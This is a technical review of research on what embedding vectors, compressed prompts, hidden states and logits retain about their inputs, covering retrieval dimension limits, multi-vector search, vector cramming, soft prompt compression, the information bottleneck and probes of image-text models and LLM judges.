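BRIGHT is a collection of difficult questions that often share few words with their relevant documents. Training raised recall across its 12 subjects to 98.2% on the training queries but only 24.5% on new ones. Wikum and colleagues conclude that the query encoder is usually a greater obstacle than the layout of the document vectors. The main exception is TREC-COVID, whose queries have almost 500 relevant documents each. The researchers found no query vector that could separate all of a query's relevant documents from the rest.

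The near-perfect scores in the first column show that a correct ranking exists for most queries. They show much less about what the document vectors encode, because fitting a new query vector to each set of answers is like testing a probe on its own training data. Even random document vectors would get near-perfect scores. If 50,000 documents had random unit vectors of 768 numbers, the sum of any two would have a dot product of about 1 with each of those two and rarely more than 0.25 with any other. Using that sum as the query vector would rank the right two documents first, even though the vectors encode nothing about the documents' content.

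It is unclear whether LIMIT's details are in the vectors but don't affect the ranking, or whether the encoder has largely lost them. LIMIT's documents have around 100 tokens, and the Vec2Text attack misses many words at that length. A probe for "likes quokkas", tested on people it was not trained on, would give more direct evidence.

Wikum and colleagues also prove that a good query encoder can exist and still be extremely hard to learn. In their artificial task, each document has a code of zeros and ones, and each digit of the right code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. Changing "waterproof insulated jacket" to "lightweight waterproof jacket" can therefore change the right answer completely. A small network could compute the right codes, but a training method that uses only averages over the training data, as common methods roughly do, would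 need exponentially many steps to learn to do better than chance. A method that uses individual examples can solve the task quickly, and real searches probably rarely depend on whether a keyword count is odd or even. The proof therefore shows a possible cause of the gap, but not that it is the actual cause.

### One vector per token

Multi-vector search keeps a vector for every token. To compare a query with a document, it finds the best match in the document for each query vector and averages the results:

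score = (1/L) Σ_q max_p (q · p)

Here L is the number of query vectors, q ranges over those vectors, and p ranges over the document's vectors. A document that mentions quokkas once can therefore score highly, whatever the rest of it is about. Wikum and colleagues trained GTE-ModernColBERT, a model of this kind, on the same 700 LIMIT queries, and it reached 99.8% recall on the other 300. The model could not have achieved that result just by learning which 46 people are ever answers.

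Multi-vector search also suits queries that combine several requirements. If a shopper wants something black or brown and made of denim or satin, one query vector can represent the acceptable colours and another the acceptable materials. Taking the best match for each query vector works like "or", since either colour will do. Averaging those matches works like "and", since a product in the wrong material loses that part of its score.

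*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about queries with m requirements, each of which a document can meet in 4m² ways. To always rank the right documents first, a single vector needs a number of dimensions that grows exponentially with m, while a multi-vector representation needs a total of about m⁶ numbers, multiplied by a constant. The constants are enormous, though. Even with two requirements, the proof uses documents with more than 700 million yes-or-no attributes, so it doesn't show how many dimensions an online shop would need.

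For more realistic evidence, Agarwal and colleagues created ANDOR, a dataset of 50,000 clothing descriptions. Each query has seven to nine requirements, such as colour, material and season, with several acceptable options for each. Two products meet every requirement, while many others fail only one. They trained Jina Embeddings v4, which can produce either a single vector or multiple vectors from the same network. After training, recall in the top two results was 105% higher with multiple vectors than with a single one, and recall in the top 100 was 62% higher.

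This comparison holds the network and training data constant, but not storage. Jina's single vector has 2,048 numbers, and its multi-vector version has 128 per token, so any text longer than 16 tokens takes up more space as multiple vectors. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes that earlier work did not settle whether a single vector of the same total size could do as well. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it can't for their family of queries, but the ANDOR scores alone don't rule out that possibility.

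### What a single vector tends to underweight

LIMIT and ANDOR both test details that make up a small part of a document. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) notes that a single similarity score can reflect how closely two texts are related overall "while completely ignoring localized information". When a doctor searches for patients with a fever, a long note that mentions fever once may rank below a note that describes similar illnesses but never mentions fever.

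Negation is a clear example of a lost distinction. In both Frias's audit of reversed instructions and Alshehri and colleagues' tests of CLIP, the score depended more on the shared subject than on the negation.

Numbers and names can have the same problem. One of Morris and colleagues' reconstructions of the sentence about Nabo Gass had the wrong day and town but still scored 0.99. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but a search for a particular date would depend on the last hundredth of the score, where a difference in style or length could easily outweigh a difference in date.

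The later parts of a long document may not affect its vector. In Wikum and colleagues' experiments, DistilBERT received only the first 350 tokens of each document and Qwen3-Embedding-4B only the first 512. Two medical notes that differ only after a model's cutoff get identical vectors, so no query or probe can distinguish them. DistilBERT's embedding is also an average over all token positions, so a single mention of fever within the first 350 tokens may change it little.

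Some failures depend on the subject of the document. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that existing search models have blind spots for particular entities. Simple probes can predict from the embeddings which entities these are, so a system could handle them separately.

### When vectors move to another space

Converting an embedding model's vectors for use by another network can also change the distances between them. Models that answer questions about pictures usually start with an image network, and a small part called a connector then converts its vectors into ones that a language model can process. *Lost in Embeddings*, by Li, Tang and colleagues, measured how well this step preserves similarity by comparing each image's k nearest neighbours before and after the connector. Between 40 and 60% of the neighbours had changed, and larger changes were associated with worse image search.

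A connector can change which vectors are neighbours without losing information. In the first section's toy example, multiplying the second number of every vector by 1,000 is reversible, yet it would move the second fever note from behind the "no fever" note to well ahead of it.

Li and colleagues therefore also trained a network to reconstruct the original image vectors from the converted ones, patch by patch. A reversible change like the multiplication would not prevent this. The reconstruction was poor in some areas of the images, and the models were more likely to make mistakes on questions that depended on those areas. Part of the reconstruction error may come from the reconstruction network, but its link to the models' mistakes suggests that the connector removes some visual details or makes them harder to use.

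## How much context can be packed into a few vectors?

Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, so a text of 32 tokens needs at most about 500 bits. A vector of 768 16-bit numbers holds 12,288 bits, which is enough for 787 tokens. But the Vec2Text attack missed many of the words in texts of 128 tokens, so storage space can't be the only limit.

The bit count assumes that every pattern of bits in the vector stands for a different text, that the encoder can produce every pattern, and that the reader can tell them all apart. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a more cautious formula. It counts only a vector's effective coordinates, d_eff, and the number of distinguishable values that each can take, B. The capacity of m vectors in bits is then

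m · d_eff · log₂ B

If an encoder used only 100 of the 768 numbers effectively, and the reader could distinguish only four values of each, the vector would hold 200 bits, or about 13 tokens. Similarly, even when the bound on dimensions for search allows good vectors to exist, a trained encoder may not find them.

### Searching for the best vector for one text

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, did without an encoder. They put one extra vector m in front of a text, where a token's vector would normally go, and kept the language model's weights fixed. They then adjusted the numbers in m by gradient descent to minimise

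−Σ log p(tᵢ | m, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

which is the model's total surprise at the text's tokens. Each text got its own vector after up to 5,000 steps, which took 10 to 20 minutes for larger models and longer texts. A text counted as stored if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens, given m and the correct earlier tokens. The table compares the longest stored texts with the limit from the bit count.

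| Model | Numbers in the vector | Limit from bit count, tokens | Passages from books, tokens | Random words, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 787 | 80 | 65 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,098 | 512 | 288 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 1,931 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 2,897 | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 3,862 | 1,568 | 792 |

Book passages can be longer than random ones because the model can predict much of an ordinary text, and the vector has to supply only the rest. Kuratov and colleagues measured the vector's contribution as the drop in the model's uncertainty about the text. For Llama 3.1 8B, this was about 4,900 bits for books, 4,800 for fan fiction published after the model's release and 4,500 for random words. The vector therefore supplies a roughly fixed amount of information. At 3 bits of uncertainty per token, 4,800 bits are enough for 1,600 tokens,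 but at 6 bits per token they are enough for only 800. The similar result for new fan fiction also shows that the model was not just reproducing memorised books.

The vector takes up one position in the model's input instead of 1,568, but it saves no disk space, since its 65,536 bits are more than the original text needs. Trained encoders, which compress a text without a separate search, achieve only about a tenfold reduction if the text has to remain fully recoverable.

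A vector can also meet the 99% accuracy threshold and still fail to reproduce most of the text. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that the remaining errors fall mostly on the first two tokens. When a model has to continue from its own output, a wrong first token throws off everything after it. In one set of runs on Llama 3.1 8B, vectors with 99.1% accuracy reproduced only 0.4% of the text this way.

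They therefore lengthened the text one token at a time, moving on only when the model predicted every token correctly. This method stored 1,438 tokens on average, but the model reproduced only about 68% of them when generating the text on its own. The search had stopped as soon as the correct token's logit was slightly above the rest, so tiny numerical differences between processing the text all at once and token by token could change which token ranked first. Requiring a logit lead of at least 1, and concentrating the search on tokens without that lead, made reproduction perfect but cut the average length to 700 tokens. Making the two computations match recovered most of the tokens the model had missed, without shortening the text.

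### Why a searched vector says little about encoders

The search had access to the text and could make thousands of corrections for that text alone, whereas an encoder must apply the same learned rule to every text, usually in a single pass. The difference resembles the one in the previous section between fitting a query vector to known answers and training a query encoder.

The vectors found by search also seem to follow no rule that an encoder could easily learn. When Kuratov and colleagues started from different random vectors, their solutions for the same text were widely scattered, and many were no more alike than the vectors for two different texts. Mixing two working vectors for one text produced errors. *CoRoVA* (2025), a project on code completion, tried to train a small network to convert ordinary embeddings into such vectors. The network could memorise only a small set of them,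 and slight changes to a vector often produced completely different text.

The capacity also depends heavily on the model that reads the vector. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama 3.1 8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained it. From a vector of the same size, it could recover 97 tokens with one layer, 184 with two and 400 with four.

*GradMem* (2026) shows how much a vector's capacity depends on the long search. It trains a system to write a text into memory with only one or two steps of gradient descent. On Llama 3.2 3B, one vector held about 32 tokens at 99% accuracy this way, compared with 1,024 tokens after a full search on the same model.

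### Reciting a text without being able to use it

Tarasov and colleagues also tested whether a model can use a text stored in this way. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most likely of four continuations of a short text, they put the text's vector in front of the text. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where chance is 25%, even though it could still read the text. When SmolLM2 1.7B, a smaller model, was given only the vector, its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 34.6%.

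In another test, Llama 3.1 8B answered exam questions after seeing five worked examples. Compressing only the examples lowered its accuracy from 63.2% to 48.1%. When the question was compressed too, the model produced no readable answers, whereas adding a random vector had little effect. The model may have recited the prompt instead of answering because the search had optimised the vector to make it do so.

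In some layers, the stored vector received 20 to 60% of the attention from other positions. To test whether this lowered accuracy, Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to the vector in chosen layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Blocking it in individual late layers, where it received the most attention, changed little. Blocking it in the first several layers brought HellaSwag accuracy back to normal and ruined the reconstruction. The damage therefore begins in the early layers, where the model also picks up the information it needs to recite the text, and the heavy attention is an effect rather than the cause. The return to normal accuracy is expected, because the original text was still in the prompt and the model only had to ignore the vector.

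### What a trained prompt compressor loses

Soft prompt compression trains an encoder to turn a prompt into a few vectors, which the language model receives in place of tokens. Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025) examined one such method, xRAG, in *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*. xRAG uses a small trained network to convert a text's search embedding into a single input vector for the language model Mistral 7B. For comparison, they tested LLMLingua, which shortens a prompt by deleting words.

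The first measure was how many answers exactly matched the correct one. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, while TriviaQA questions test general knowledge and come with supporting documents. In the mathematics test, the compressed text consisted of worked examples.

| Test | Full text | xRAG | LLMLingua | No text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, all documents | 66.4% | 29.7% | 30.6% | 27.6% |
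| HotpotQA, relevant paragraphs only | 77.2% | 37.4% | 69.6% | 27.6% |
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 69.1% | 72.7% | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 47.7% | 33.6% | 30.5% | 44.0% |

The last column is needed to interpret the others. On HotpotQA with all documents, xRAG scored only two points more than Mistral did with no documents. xRAG scored much higher on TriviaQA, at 69.1%, but Mistral could already give most of those answers without documents. In mathematics, compressed examples led to worse results than no examples.

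To measure grounding, Łajewska and colleagues had another language model split each response into claims and rate how well the source supported them. For summaries of scientific papers, the average rating fell from 0.97 with the full text to 0.39 with xRAG. A standard measure of similarity to a reference summary fell only from 0.834 to 0.803, so it barely reflected the unsupported claims.

They then asked Mistral to write out the text that a vector encoded and counted how many of the original's named entities, including people, dates and numbers, reappeared. With one vector per text, only 25 to 28% of them reappeared. The general topic usually survived, as expected from an embedding trained for search.

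Giving each sentence its own vector made results worse at first, because xRAG had trained mostly on longer passages, each represented by one vector. Łajewska and colleagues retrained the small network, first on single sentences and then on texts with one vector per sentence. Reconstructions from sentence vectors then contained about 50% of the entities, up from 13%, and 50% of the plain numbers, up from 9%.

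Given only the relevant HotpotQA paragraphs, the retrained system scored 46.2% with sentence vectors, compared with 37.5% for the original system with a single vector. Given all the documents, the retrained system scored only 14.5%, compared with 28.6% for the original. Finer compression restored many details, but Mistral, whose weights were frozen, could not pick out the relevant ones from a long sequence of unfamiliar vectors.

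### What the last hidden state retains

After reading a text, a language model already has a vector that might serve as a memory of it, the hidden state at the last token. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) measured how well this state, taken from the last layer, works as a memory. Badger froze the model, expanded the state into one vector per token position with a trained projection, and trained a decoder to reproduce the text. The table shows the percentage of tokens the decoder got right.

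| Model that produced the state | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 34.8 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 35.7 | 12.7 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Small transformer, next-token training | – | – | – | 5.0 |
| Small transformer, further trained for search | – | – | – | 5.3 |
| Small transformer, untrained | – | – | – | 4.7 |
| Small transformer, trained to reproduce its input | – | – | 95.4 | 43.3 |

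Predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones. After "Maria Lopez, 47, has a fever, so the nurse gave her", the next word depends much more on the fever than on the patient's name or age. If a later word does require the name, attention can retrieve it from its original position. The last hidden state therefore does not need to hold the whole text, and next-token training does not reward storing it there. A network trained to rebuild its input from one vector, however, has to store the whole input in that vector.

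The states may still hold the information despite the low scores. According to the injectivity theorem, different prompts almost certainly have different last states, and Badger's decoders were limited to roughly 24 hours on a modern processor. The test also seems to underestimate what a state holds. When Badger froze the network trained to reproduce its input and trained a new decoder for it, the score at 512 tokens was 33.5% instead of 43.3%, still far above the 5% for next-token training. Untrained networks of two different designs both scored 4.67%, which may be what a decoder gets by always guessing a common token, so a score of 5% probably means the decoder recovered almost nothing from the state.

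Badger also built models in which an encoder turns each block of 256 tokens into one memory embedding for a decoder to read. When trained only to predict the next token, such a model copied an earlier passage with 43.7% accuracy, hardly better than its 43.2% accuracy at predicting ordinary text, so the memory contributed almost nothing. Training it to both copy and predict raised copying accuracy to 86.1% and lowered prediction accuracy by only about a point. In that test the decoder saw the correct preceding tokens at every step. A model trained and tested with only the memory embeddings to copy from reached 50.6%.

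### Which later questions a compressed context can answer

People often compress a text without knowing what someone will ask about it. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) warns that a vector made without the question "can silently drop the bits a future query needs". Questions about the general topic are the safest, since the topic survived even when xRAG compressed a text to a single vector. The model also tends to do well on questions it could answer from its own knowledge, but the compressed text may contribute little to those answers.

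Questions are much harder when the text contradicts common knowledge or when the answer depends on exactly how the words relate. *When Less is More* (2026) tested both kinds of question, using trained compressors of different sizes with the same decoder. For the first kind, the researchers altered facts in the texts, so that one stated that Einstein was born in France. The second kind included questions about who did what to whom and what an exception applied to. The table gives results for the smallest and largest Llama compressors, including BLEU scores, which measure how closely the decoder reproduced the text.

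| Tokens per vector | Compressor size | BLEU | Altered facts, correct | Exact relations, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 billion | 94 | 83% | 82% |
| 4 | 90 billion | 97 | 71% | 64% |
| 16 | 1 billion | 82 | 78% | 83% |
| 16 | 90 billion | 86 | 65% | 60% |
| 64 | 1 billion | 19 | 53% | 39% |
| 64 | 90 billion | 33 | 53% | 28% |

At each compression rate, the larger compressor reproduced the text more closely, but its answers were never better and usually worse. It more often replaced an unusual fact with the expected one, or kept the right words but changed how they were related. All sizes were trained with the same procedure, and a different one might suit the large compressors better. Still, a high reconstruction score does not guarantee a correct answer about a detail, and at 64 tokens per vector neither compressor was reliable.

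Training can make exact details easier to recover at moderate compression. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (Li, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) describes compressors that pack 4, 8 or 16 tokens into each vector, each trained on nearly 400 billion tokens. Unlike xRAG, the method also adjusts the language model that reads the vectors. Part of the training is repeating compressed texts word for word. On several long-text tests, these compressors offered a better combination of accuracy, speed and memory use than earlier methods.

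Li and colleagues also let a model skim the compressed text and then reopen the original wording of any passage it needs. The vectors only have to show where an answer is likely to be. To find a dose in a long medical record, the model has to recognise the passage about medication from its vectors, but it can read the number in the original text.

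## What do a model's internal states hold about a case beyond its verdict?

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to decide whether a patient should see a doctor today, and the decision depends on eight yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the patient has a fever, is pregnant or lives alone. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible cases, and if all of them are equally likely, identifying a patient's case takes eight bits. The model's yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit. If half of the cases get a yes, learning the verdict narrows the 256 possibilities to 128. If only 16 cases get a yes, a yes is more informative but rare, and the verdict carries about 0.34 bits on average.

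The model may compute much more than it outputs. It answers "yes" if the logit for "yes" is higher than for "no", and the gap between the two can take many values. Suppose the gap equals the number of circumstances that apply, out of eight, minus 4.5. The verdict then shows only whether at least five apply, while the gap gives the exact number, about 2.5 bits of information. If the circumstances instead added 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, the gap would identify the case exactly, because each total from 0 to 255 comes from only one combination. A hidden state with thousands of numbers can easily hold all eight circumstances.

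A network doesn't have to keep these details, though, and one influential theory predicts that training makes networks discard information that doesn't affect the answer.

### The information bottleneck

According to the information bottleneck principle, an ideal representation keeps what is relevant to the answer and as little else as possible. If X is the input, Y the right answer and T the representation, the ideal T minimises

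I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where β sets how much a bit about the answer is worth, compared with the cost of keeping a bit about the input. Suppose that half of the clinic's 256 cases should get a yes and that β is 3. A representation that keeps all eight circumstances scores 8 − 3 = 5, and one that keeps nothing scores 0. One that keeps only the right verdict scores 1 − 3 = −2, which is the best possible score.

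Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that ordinary training moves networks towards this ideal. Their task resembled the clinic's. It had 12 yes-or-no inputs, giving 4,096 equally likely patterns, and a label that carried about one bit of information. The networks' hidden units used tanh, a function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's value fell into.

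Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that training had two phases. In the first few hundred passes through the training data, the hidden layers gained information about the label. Over thousands of further passes, the layers lost information about the input. The researchers attributed this compression to the random fluctuations of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small sample of the data. They also believed that compression was largely responsible for the networks' success on new cases.

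### Does training really discard irrelevant detail?

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, traced most of the effect to the tanh activation and the bins used to measure information. If a unit multiplies its input by a weight of 1 and then applies tanh, the inputs 0.3 and 0.4 give about 0.29 and 0.38, which fall into different bins. If training raises the weight to 10, the same inputs give about 0.995 and 0.999, which fall into the same bin. The measured information drops, even though the unit still gives the two inputs different values and the network does no binning.

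When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with the ReLU, which does not squeeze large values together, the measured information about the input rose throughout training. Tanh networks still compressed when every update used the whole training set, so compression did not require random fluctuations in the updates. Compression also did not go with success on new cases, since some networks that compressed still overfitted and others did well without compressing.

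One intuition behind the theory held up in a network with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. During training, information about the irrelevant inputs grew and then shrank, even though information about the whole input kept rising. But this calculation assumes a fixed amount of noise in the hidden layer. The drop shows only that the irrelevant inputs came to have less effect on the layer's vectors, which may still encode them.

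The dispute has continued, largely because results depend on how researchers estimate mutual information. According to *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026), many of the earlier analyses are unreliable even on whether a compression phase exists. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by measuring how much of a layer's input a linear reader can rebuild from its output. In seven of the nine image networks they tested, the recoverable share fell from nearly everything in the first layer to between 10 and 40% in the last, excluding layers that process single positions. The main predictor of this share was how many numbers a layer outputs relative to how much its input varies. Trained weights did not consistently keep more or less of the input than random ones, so much of the loss comes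 from the network's design rather than from training.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning is Forgetting* that the two phases appear in the 7- and 32-billion-weight versions of the open language model OLMo2, but not in the 1-billion-weight version. They scaled each hidden state to length one, compared it with a set of random directions and assigned it mostly to the nearest ones, a softer form of binning. They then estimated how much the result reveals about the current token and up to three tokens before it. A fall in this estimate means that the states for different short contexts point in more similar directions than before. The injectivity theorem implies that different prompts almost certainly still have different states, so "forgetting" here can mean only that the states are close in direction, like the toy vectors (1, 0.001) and (1, −0.001).

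The estimate may still track something useful. Across 47 open models, those that kept more information about the following text per bit about the preceding text tended to do better on six benchmarks, with a moderate correlation of 0.52. But the estimate can't show which details of a case remain in a model's internal states when it gives its verdict. To find that out, researchers have to keep the case the same, ask the model one question about it, and probe its internal states for the other details.

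### One yes-or-no question about a picture

*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, tested three models that accept both images and text. The main experiment used 2,400 computer-generated pictures, each containing three to ten objects. Each object was a small or large cube, sphere or cylinder, made of metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. The researchers asked the model whether a picture contained a particular object, such as a gray rubber cube, and told it to reply in one word. They also added three kinds of noise at various strengths to copies of the pictures, which often changed the answer from yes to no.

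They then trained linear probes on the hidden states at the position where the model answers and, separately, on lists of its final logits. The shortest list held the top two logits, for "Yes" and "No". Longer lists added tokens that sometimes had high logits but that the model would hardly ever output. All versions of a picture went into the same set, either training or test. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 11B, using the hidden state from the best layer for each property. Lower errors are better.

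| What the probe predicted | Guessing | Hidden state | Top 2 logits | Top 80 or so | Top 600 or so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the noise (squared error) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Kind of noise | 33% | 100% | 51% | 97% | 100% |
| Queried object's shape | 33% | 100% | 37% | 98% | 100% |
| Queried object's colour | 12.5% | 78% | 14% | 75% | 78% |
| Queried object's size | 50% | 83% | 55% | 72% | 81% |
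| Queried object's material | 50% | 78% | 51% | 65% | 76% |
| Queried object's position, nine areas | 11% | 28% | 11% | 22% | 26% |
| Number of other objects (average error) | 2.00 | 0.73 | 1.78 | 1.18 | 0.88 |
| Four properties of the other objects | 50% | 56–85% | 50% | 50–67% | 53–77% |

The hidden state held far more information than the answer required. A probe could identify the type of noise in the picture exactly and estimate the number of other objects to within about one, though the question concerned neither. Accuracy was near-perfect for the noise and the queried object's shape but not for the background, although Fedzechkina and colleagues describe it as near-perfect for nearly all of these properties. For two of the four properties of the other objects (colour, size, material and shape), the probes scored 60% or less, where guessing gives 50%.

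The top two logits revealed almost nothing about the objects. With an error of 0.77, a probe using these two numbers explained only 23% of the variation in noise strength, although the study's text describes its accuracy as high. One likely reason for the weak result is that the score for "Yes" is low both when noise hides a cube and when there is no cube, and the test included both kinds of question.

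Some of the high scores for the queried object may come from the question and not the picture. The question always named the object's shape, and it added a colour, size or material if the shape alone did not identify the object. A probe for shape could succeed by detecting the word "cube". Fedzechkina and colleagues checked this for the other properties by comparing questions that mentioned a property with questions that did not. Probes did better on mentioned properties, but they also predicted unmentioned ones with high accuracy from roughly 20 logits, about half the model's number of layers. The results for noise and background objects do not have this problem, because no question mentioned them.

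### Why unused logits reveal so much

Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state, with a different set of fixed weights for each token. Suppose the state has two numbers, v for the verdict and c for the colour, and the logits are v for "Yes", −v for "No" and c − 20 for "sky". If v and c are always between −5 and 5, the model will never answer "sky", and colour does not affect its choice between "Yes" and "No". But anyone who sees the logit for "sky" can add 20 to recover c exactly.

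The same reasoning applies to real models. Each logit gives a linear equation in the numbers that make up the final state, so 4,096 sufficiently different logits are generally enough to recover a state of 4,096 numbers. Recovering a single property can take far fewer. Removing irrelevant information from the verdict therefore does not remove it from the full list of logits, and ordinary training puts little pressure on the unused logits to be uninformative.

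This has consequences for privacy. In a second experiment, Fedzechkina and colleagues showed the models ordinary photographs, asked about something other than people, such as a bicycle, and probed for whether the photograph contained a person. Probes on the hidden states were right 93 or 94% of the time, depending on the model. Probes on the top two logits reached only 50%, the same as guessing, but those on lists of several hundred logits reached 90 to 92%.

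Outsiders usually see much less. Several commercial services reveal only the 20 highest logits for each answer. With only these 20, probes for the presence of a person scored at most 62%. On the computer-generated pictures, Llama's top 20 logits still revealed the queried object's colour 36% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, but almost nothing about the other objects. Only 100 training queries were enough for some accuracy above chance.

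### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Researchers can also follow how the scores for "Yes" and "No" develop before the last layer. The logit lens, which Brauer and colleagues used on filler tokens, takes the hidden state h from an earlier layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

logits = W · norm(h)

Here norm is the model's last normalisation step and W is the matrix that produces its logits. This can give misleading scores if the earlier layer stores the same information along different directions. The tuned lens corrects for such differences with a learned matrix A and offset b for each layer:

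logits = W · norm(A h + b)

Training adjusts A and b so that the scores from each layer predict the model's final output as well as possible. The tuned lens is trained, like a probe, but on the model's own outputs instead of labels that people supply.

Applying the tuned lens to every layer of Llama gives about 80 scores for "Yes" and "No", the same number as the final logits in the shorter of the table's two long lists. Linear probes did about as well on these scores as on the list. They predicted the queried object's colour with 66% accuracy, compared with 75% from the list, and its size with 73%, compared with 72%. A small neural network got somewhat more about the background from the layer-by-layer scores. Someone could therefore learn roughly as much about the picture from 80 final logits as from the scores for the two possible answers at every layer.

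### When a judge gives the wrong verdict

In the Apple study, the correct labels were facts about a picture. The number of cubes does not depend on anyone's opinion, so a probe that predicts it on new pictures has recovered a fact about the case. A probe that predicts a different verdict from the one the model gave is harder to interpret.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained such probes on judges, which are language models used to decide which of two answers to a question is better. Companies and researchers use judges to rank other models and to produce training data. The paper's main test was LLMBar-adversarial, a set of questions for which the worse answer looks better, for example because it is longer or more polished. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open models as judges and compared each verdict with a human label.

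Each judge was given the two answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged over the orders so that position could not decide the result. They trained the probes without changing the judges. For each probe, they compressed the difference in the residual stream to 48 numbers, fitted a logistic regression to the human labels, and tested it on pairs not used in the fitting. The table shows agreement with the human labels, averaged over the judges.

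| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Verdict, one order | 48.3% |
| Verdict, averaged over both orders | 45.6% |
| Always prefer the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Probe on the residual stream | 84.6% |
| Same probe, after removal of surface features | 68.6% |
| Same, trained on shuffled labels | 50.7% |

The judges' verdicts were less accurate than chance. Averaging over both answer orders made them slightly worse, because the judges' bias towards one position had partly hidden their bias towards longer answers. The probe scored 39 points higher than the averaged verdicts.

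But choosing the shorter answer, without reading either, improves on them by 34. A probe that only detected length and reversed the judge's bias would therefore get most of the gain. To test for this, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and used regression to remove from the states whatever these features could predict. The probe then scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when the labels were shuffled. In a separate check on pairs balanced for length, the probe scored 68.4% and the averaged verdict scored 48.2%.

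So the states contain some information about quality that is not just length, but it is hard to say how much. The regression removes only linear effects of the nine features and does not account for other features, such as a confident tone. It may also remove too much, because on a test where the shorter answer is usually better, removing everything related to length also removes real information about quality. A classifier trained directly on the text of the answers would help show how much the judges' own processing adds.

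### Small gains on most other tests

Mukherjee and Sitaram repeated the comparison on seven other human preference datasets. The second column shows how well a classifier predicts the label from length alone, after learning from the labels whether shorter or longer answers tend to win.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders | Probe on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
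| LLMBar-adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy part | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The probe produced large gains only on the two benchmarks where length best predicts the label. It added almost nothing on Chatbot Arena and JudgeBench, and did worse than the verdict on HH-RLHF. The study also reports that probes beat the verdict on all eight benchmarks, but that comparison uses verdicts from a single order. Averaging the verdicts over both orders already raises mean agreement from 57.7% to 62.5% without any labels.

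The better length alone predicted the labels, the more the probe tended to improve on the single-order verdict (rank correlation 0.90). Mukherjee and Sitaram recommend checking how well length predicts the labels before deciding whether probing is worthwhile. This is sensible practical advice, but the correlation counts against treating the probe's gain as evidence of what judges represent, because a probe that mostly learned length would produce the same pattern. On RewardBench 2, the length classifier outperformed the probe.

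They also tested judges that score one answer at a time against a rubric, a written list of criteria. They predicted that probing would not help here, because without a competing answer, neither position nor relative length can mislead the judge. Probing did not help. On two sets of 80 human scores for answers in Indian languages, the probe's correlation with the human scores was 0.017 and −0.053.

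This null result is weaker support for their explanation than it seems, because the judges' scores also had almost no correlation with the human ones (−0.006 and 0.013). If the output stage caused all the error in the pairwise tests, and rubric scoring avoided that error, the judges' scores should have agreed well with the human scores. The judges may have been unable to assess these answers, the human scores may have been noisy, or 80 examples may have been too few to train a probe. Mukherjee and Sitaram also cite earlier work by Lai and colleagues, who did improve the scoring of single answers by combining logits from several layers.

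### Decodable, influential or used

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims about a judge:

1. A probe can decode the human preference from its internal states.
2. Changing those states changes its verdict.
3. The judge used the decoded preference to reach its verdict.

The probes are evidence that the preference can be decoded. To test whether the states influence the verdict, the researchers edited them in 41 judges while the judges ran. In one test, they showed the judge the same pair of answers in the opposite order, recorded the residual stream at the position where the judge answers, and copied it into the original run. In the median judge, this started to reverse the verdict 58% of the way through the layers, whereas the logit lens did not show the final verdict until 91%. So the middle layers already hold something that determines the verdict, in a form that the final matrix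 can't yet convert into the verdict.

Other edits changed the biases. Switching off a few attention heads reduced the bias towards one position by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Projecting out a direction associated with length changed a measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11.

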